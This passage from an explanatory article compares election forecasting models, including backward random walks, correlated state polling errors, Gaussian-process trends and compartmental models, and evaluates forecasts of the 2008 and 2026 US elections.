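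The national part produces mean reversion that a single-state model could not. Two months before the vote, Obama was polling below his fundamentals forecast in most states, so δ was negative. Because δ had to return to zero by election day, his projected share rose everywhere. In Florida this moved the projection towards the state's own prior. In Indiana, where he was already slightly ahead of the prior, it moved the projection further above it. This was the right direction, because the original forecast for Indiana was 5.5 points too low.

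Linzer tested the model by replaying the 2008 campaign with state polls from its final six months and refitting the model every two weeks. He also tried a cruder prior, each state's average Democratic share over the previous four elections. The average absolute errors across states were:

| | Abramowitz prior | Past-votes prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 3.4 points (early), 2.6 (late) | 4.2 points |
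| With polls up to four months before | about 3.1 | about 3.2 |
| With polls up to election day | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Early polls improved the forecast with the worse prior more, making the two forecasts nearly equal. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. By election day, the predicted winner was wrong only in Indiana, where the result was still inside the 90% interval.

This is an impressive record for one election, but Linzer ran the test in hindsight, and the model has no term for a bias shared by all the polls. That omission did little harm with the 2008 state polls. Even so, the 90% intervals contained the result in 80% to 90% of states until the last two weeks, and in fewer than 80% after that. Linzer attributes the shortfall mainly to states with few polls. One would also expect a shortfall from a model whose uncertainty about election day shrinks towards zero as polls accumulate.

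Stoetzer and colleagues ran into the same problem when they extended the backward walk to elections with several parties. They replaced the logit with the logarithm of each party's share relative to a reference party, and let the parties' daily steps correlate. They also gave each polling firm its own bias for each party, but required these biases to sum to zero across firms, which rules out an error common to all firms. On past German elections the model's intervals were too narrow, so they added an error based on how far polls had missed in earlier elections. The 95% intervals then contained 94% of the party results from the last four elections.

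Their forecasts for the German election of September 2017 ran from 150 days to two days before the vote. The final forecast had a root-mean-square error of 1.9 points per party. Between 116 and 36 days before the vote, the prior kept the forecast for the Christian Democrats closer to their eventual share than the monthly polling averages were. However, it made the forecast for the Social Democrats too slow to follow a sharp fall in their support over the same period.

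### When states miss together

*The Economist*'s 2020 and 2024 models build on Linzer's and add an explicit polling error for every state. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* describes how state preferences follow correlated random walks backwards from a prior based on Abramowitz's model and past votes. A state poll measures preference in that state plus the state's polling error, and a national poll measures a weighted average of these sums across states. Further terms account for the polling firm, the interview method and whether the poll sampled likely voters, registered voters or all adults.

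The polling errors have a mean of zero and are correlated across states. This correlation has little effect on the forecast for any one state but a large effect on the chance of winning overall. Suppose a candidate needs three states and has a 75% chance in each. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of winning all three would be 42%. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 75%, and the chance of losing all three would rise from under 2% to 25%.

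The Senate elections of 2026 show how strong such connections can be. Democrats won all six races that the *Cook Political Report* rated as toss-ups. If each race had been an independent coin flip, the chance of this would have been 1 in 64. Stevenson examined five organisations' final polls in those races and found that every poll that missed the lead by more than 5 points had understated the Democrat.

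The modellers decide which states should move together by comparing the states' past votes and populations, including race, education, age and religion. They then blend the resulting correlations with an assumption that all states are equally related, giving the demographic part a weight of three-quarters. The paper calls this weight a heuristic and says nobody has systematically validated this way of setting the correlations. The weight matters when the polls and the prior disagree, because the more closely the model ties the states together, the more easily it can move all of them towards the polls at once. They disagreed in 2016, when the fundamentals pointed to a close race and the polls had Hillary Clinton well ahead.

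### Learning the error from past Senate races

The models so far take their uncertainty from assumptions about the walk and the priors. Chen, Garnett and Montgomery (2021), in *Polls, Context, and Time*, instead train a forecast on the results of earlier Senate elections. They begin by projecting a candidate's support to election day with a straight line plus a flexible curve:

f(t) = a + bt + η(t)

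The curve, η, is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over smooth functions in which values are closely related only on nearby days. One setting controls how far the curve can depart from the line, and another controls how many days a departure lasts. The modellers choose these settings to predict past election results as well as possible, even if the curve then fits the polls less closely. For forecasts made eight weeks ahead, the chosen curve typically departs from the line by only 0.7 points. For forecasts made on election day, it typically departs by 4.6 points, so the forecast starts out nearly linear and becomes more flexible as the election approaches.

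A regression then predicts the vote from the projected support, the state's partisan leaning, whether each candidate has held elected office, and a swing for the year. Chen and colleagues fit it separately for each forecasting distance, using only polls that would have been available at that point. The regression therefore uses past elections to estimate how much of a polling lead eight weeks out tends to remain on election day, whereas a backward walk derives this from s and γ.

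They tested the model on Senate elections from 1992 to 2016 by leaving out one election year at a time. They compared it with a version that has only the straight line, with the line and curve without the regression, and with a backward random walk based on Linzer's. The following table gives the root-mean-square error in points, and the share of results that fell inside the 95% intervals:

| Model | Error, 56 days | Error, 28 days | Error, election day | Inside interval, 56 days | Inside interval, election day |
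|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, curve and regression | 8.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 92% | 95% |
| Line and regression | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 93% | 95% |
| Line and curve only | 10.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 80% | 75% |
| Backward random walk | 8.5 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 55% | 53% |

Chen and colleagues say that adding a linear trend improves significantly on a random walk. The table supports this only in part. Their full model beats the random walk, but it also includes a regression trained on past results, which the random walk lacks. Without that regression, the linear and curved trends had larger errors than the random walk at every distance from the election. They predicted the winner correctly more often, 88% against 80% at 56 days before the election, so the larger errors may come from a few very bad misses in one-sided races.

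The random walk's 95% intervals were far too narrow, containing barely half the results. Linzer's model treats polls as random samples with no shared bias, but Senate polls have more excess variance and more bias than presidential polls. Chen and colleagues also kept the tuning Linzer had chosen for presidential elections and removed the national component. The poor coverage is strong evidence against using that version for Senate races, but it isn't evidence against a random walk with realistic polling errors.

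The 2018 elections were a stricter test, because Chen and colleagues had not used them to build the model. Fifty-six days before the election, the random walk had the smallest error, 6.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the full model. By election day, the full model's error had fallen to 4.3 points and the random walk's to 5.0. The full model predicted the winner in all but one of the races. The random walk's intervals again contained only 68% of results.

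The curve adds little at long range. In the earlier elections, it changed the average absolute error by about a hundredth of a point at eight weeks and by 0.15 points on election day. The straight line therefore looks surprisingly good, given that it put candidate A at 47.3% in the day-40 example. The two versions of the line differ in how much weight they give to a trend in three polls. For forecasts six weeks ahead, Chen and colleagues' method set poll noise at 4.9 points beyond sampling error. With that much noise, their broad prior on the slope, and a prior for the result centred on 50%, a line through polls of 55%, 54% and 51% falls by 0.05 points a day instead of 0.1 and ends at about 50.1%. The standard error is 6.6 points, so the forecast barely favours either candidate.

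### Monthly forecasts over two decades

Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024), in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, offer a wider view of how accuracy changes as elections approach. They forecast presidential races from 2004 to 2020 and races for senator and governor from 2012 to 2022, once a month from July to November. Their *compartmental model* borrows its equations from the study of epidemics. It divides voters into Democrats, Republicans and the undecided. In a single state, the Democratic share D changes at the rate

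change in D per day = bUD − gD

where U is the undecided share. Undecided voters become Democrats more quickly when there are more Democrats to influence them, and Democrats return to being undecided at a constant rate, g. Republicans follow an equation of the same form, and voters in one state can influence those in another. The forecasters fit the rates to monthly polling averages and then run the equations on to election day 10,000 times, with a little random noise. There is no prior from the economy, so any mean reversion has to come from the fitted rates.

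A month before the vote, the average error in the forecast lead in swing states was 2.2 points in 2004 and 2012, 4.3 in 2020, 5.4 in 2016 and 6.4 in 2008. The error on the two-party share is half of each figure. Errors tended to fall between July and November, and forecasts were more accurate for presidential races than for Senate or governor's races. Branstetter and colleagues observe that an incumbent was running in all three years with the smallest errors, which fits research on incumbency, but five elections are too few to establish a pattern.

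They also tested the most obvious way of using past polling errors. Before fitting the model, they shifted each poll by the average amount its firm had missed by in earlier elections, and the results were mixed:

- In the 2020 presidential election, the correction reduced the swing-state error on the lead by an average of 1.8 points across the monthly forecasts. It still made the late forecasts for Nevada worse by more than 4 points.
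- In the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016 it made little difference.
- In the Senate elections of 2014 it increased the error by almost 2 points, although it helped in the other Senate years.

The correction failed in 2014 because it relied on state polls from 2008 and 2012, which had leaned towards Republicans, and so moved the 2014 polls towards the Democrats just as polls began to lean that way. A forecaster who had moved the 2026 polls towards the Republicans, based on the polling errors in 2016, 2020 and 2024, would have made the same mistake in the opposite direction.

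Someone may still have good reasons to expect a bias in one direction. Morris wrote in September 2026 that polls might be underestimating the Democrats because of how pollsters were adjusting their samples. He was right about the direction, although he later concluded that likely-voter models had caused most of the error.

### The 2026 midterm forecasts

Morris also built the midterm model at the polling site FiftyPlusOne (50+1). It combines polls, fundamentals and the ratings of professional race analysts, and gives more weight to whichever has been more accurate at the same point before past elections. Four months before the election, the fundamentals have the most weight. By election day, polls account for about half of a typical House forecast.

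Its polling component reverts towards a mean other than a tie. The president's party has nearly always lost ground between the summer and a midterm election, so at the end of July the model shifted the lead in every race by 1.7 points towards the Democrats. A 5-point national Democratic lead in the polls became a forecast lead of 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The modellers estimated the size of the model's errors from about 100,000 earlier forecasts, which they produced by running it week by week on the elections since 2006 with only the data available at the time. The errors grow with the square root of the number of days left, as they would under a random walk, and each includes a national part that affects every race. Only about ten elections contribute to the estimate of that national part, so the model uses a distribution with fatter tails than the normal. In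 these tests, candidates given a 75% chance in the summer won about 82% of the time, so the model was slightly too cautious about individual seats at that stage.

Several forecasters published chances of a Democratic House majority months before the vote:

| Forecaster | Early forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | about 90%, earlier in the year | 92% to 93% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 85%, August 3 | 98% |
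| Decision Desk HQ | 62%, July 15 | 84% |

The early figures come from Grayzel's *A Very Sound Midterm Forecast*, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), and a press release by the election-data company Decision Desk HQ (2026). Morris (2026) collected the final figures in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

All three early forecasts favoured the eventual winner of the House. They differed on the Senate, where Decision Desk HQ gave the Republicans a 57% chance of keeping control and FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 55% chance of winning it. On election eve, FiftyPlusOne put the Democrats' chance at 79%, while *The Economist* still gave each party about an even chance. The Democrats won control with 56 seats.

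The early forecasts of the margin were less successful. On August 3, 92 days before the vote, FiftyPlusOne expected the Democrats to win the national House vote by 7 points, plus or minus 5, and to take 230 seats (range 211 to 253). They won the vote by about 14 points and were heading for 255 to 260 seats, outside both ranges. Only about 2 points of the 7-point miss had appeared in the polls by the last three weeks, so predicting movement up to then more accurately would have removed only about 2 points of the error.

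Forecasters who use the same polls can also be wrong together. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, pointed out on election day that the forecasts and the prediction markets were both based, directly or indirectly, on polls and the record of past polling errors. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

The House result is weak evidence about which early forecast was best. FiftyPlusOne gave that result an 85% chance and Decision Desk HQ gave it 62%, so it was 1.4 times as probable under FiftyPlusOne's forecast. A single election could easily produce a ratio of that size in favour of the worse model. Hundreds of individual races provide more information, but a national polling error affects them all, so they amount to far fewer separate tests.
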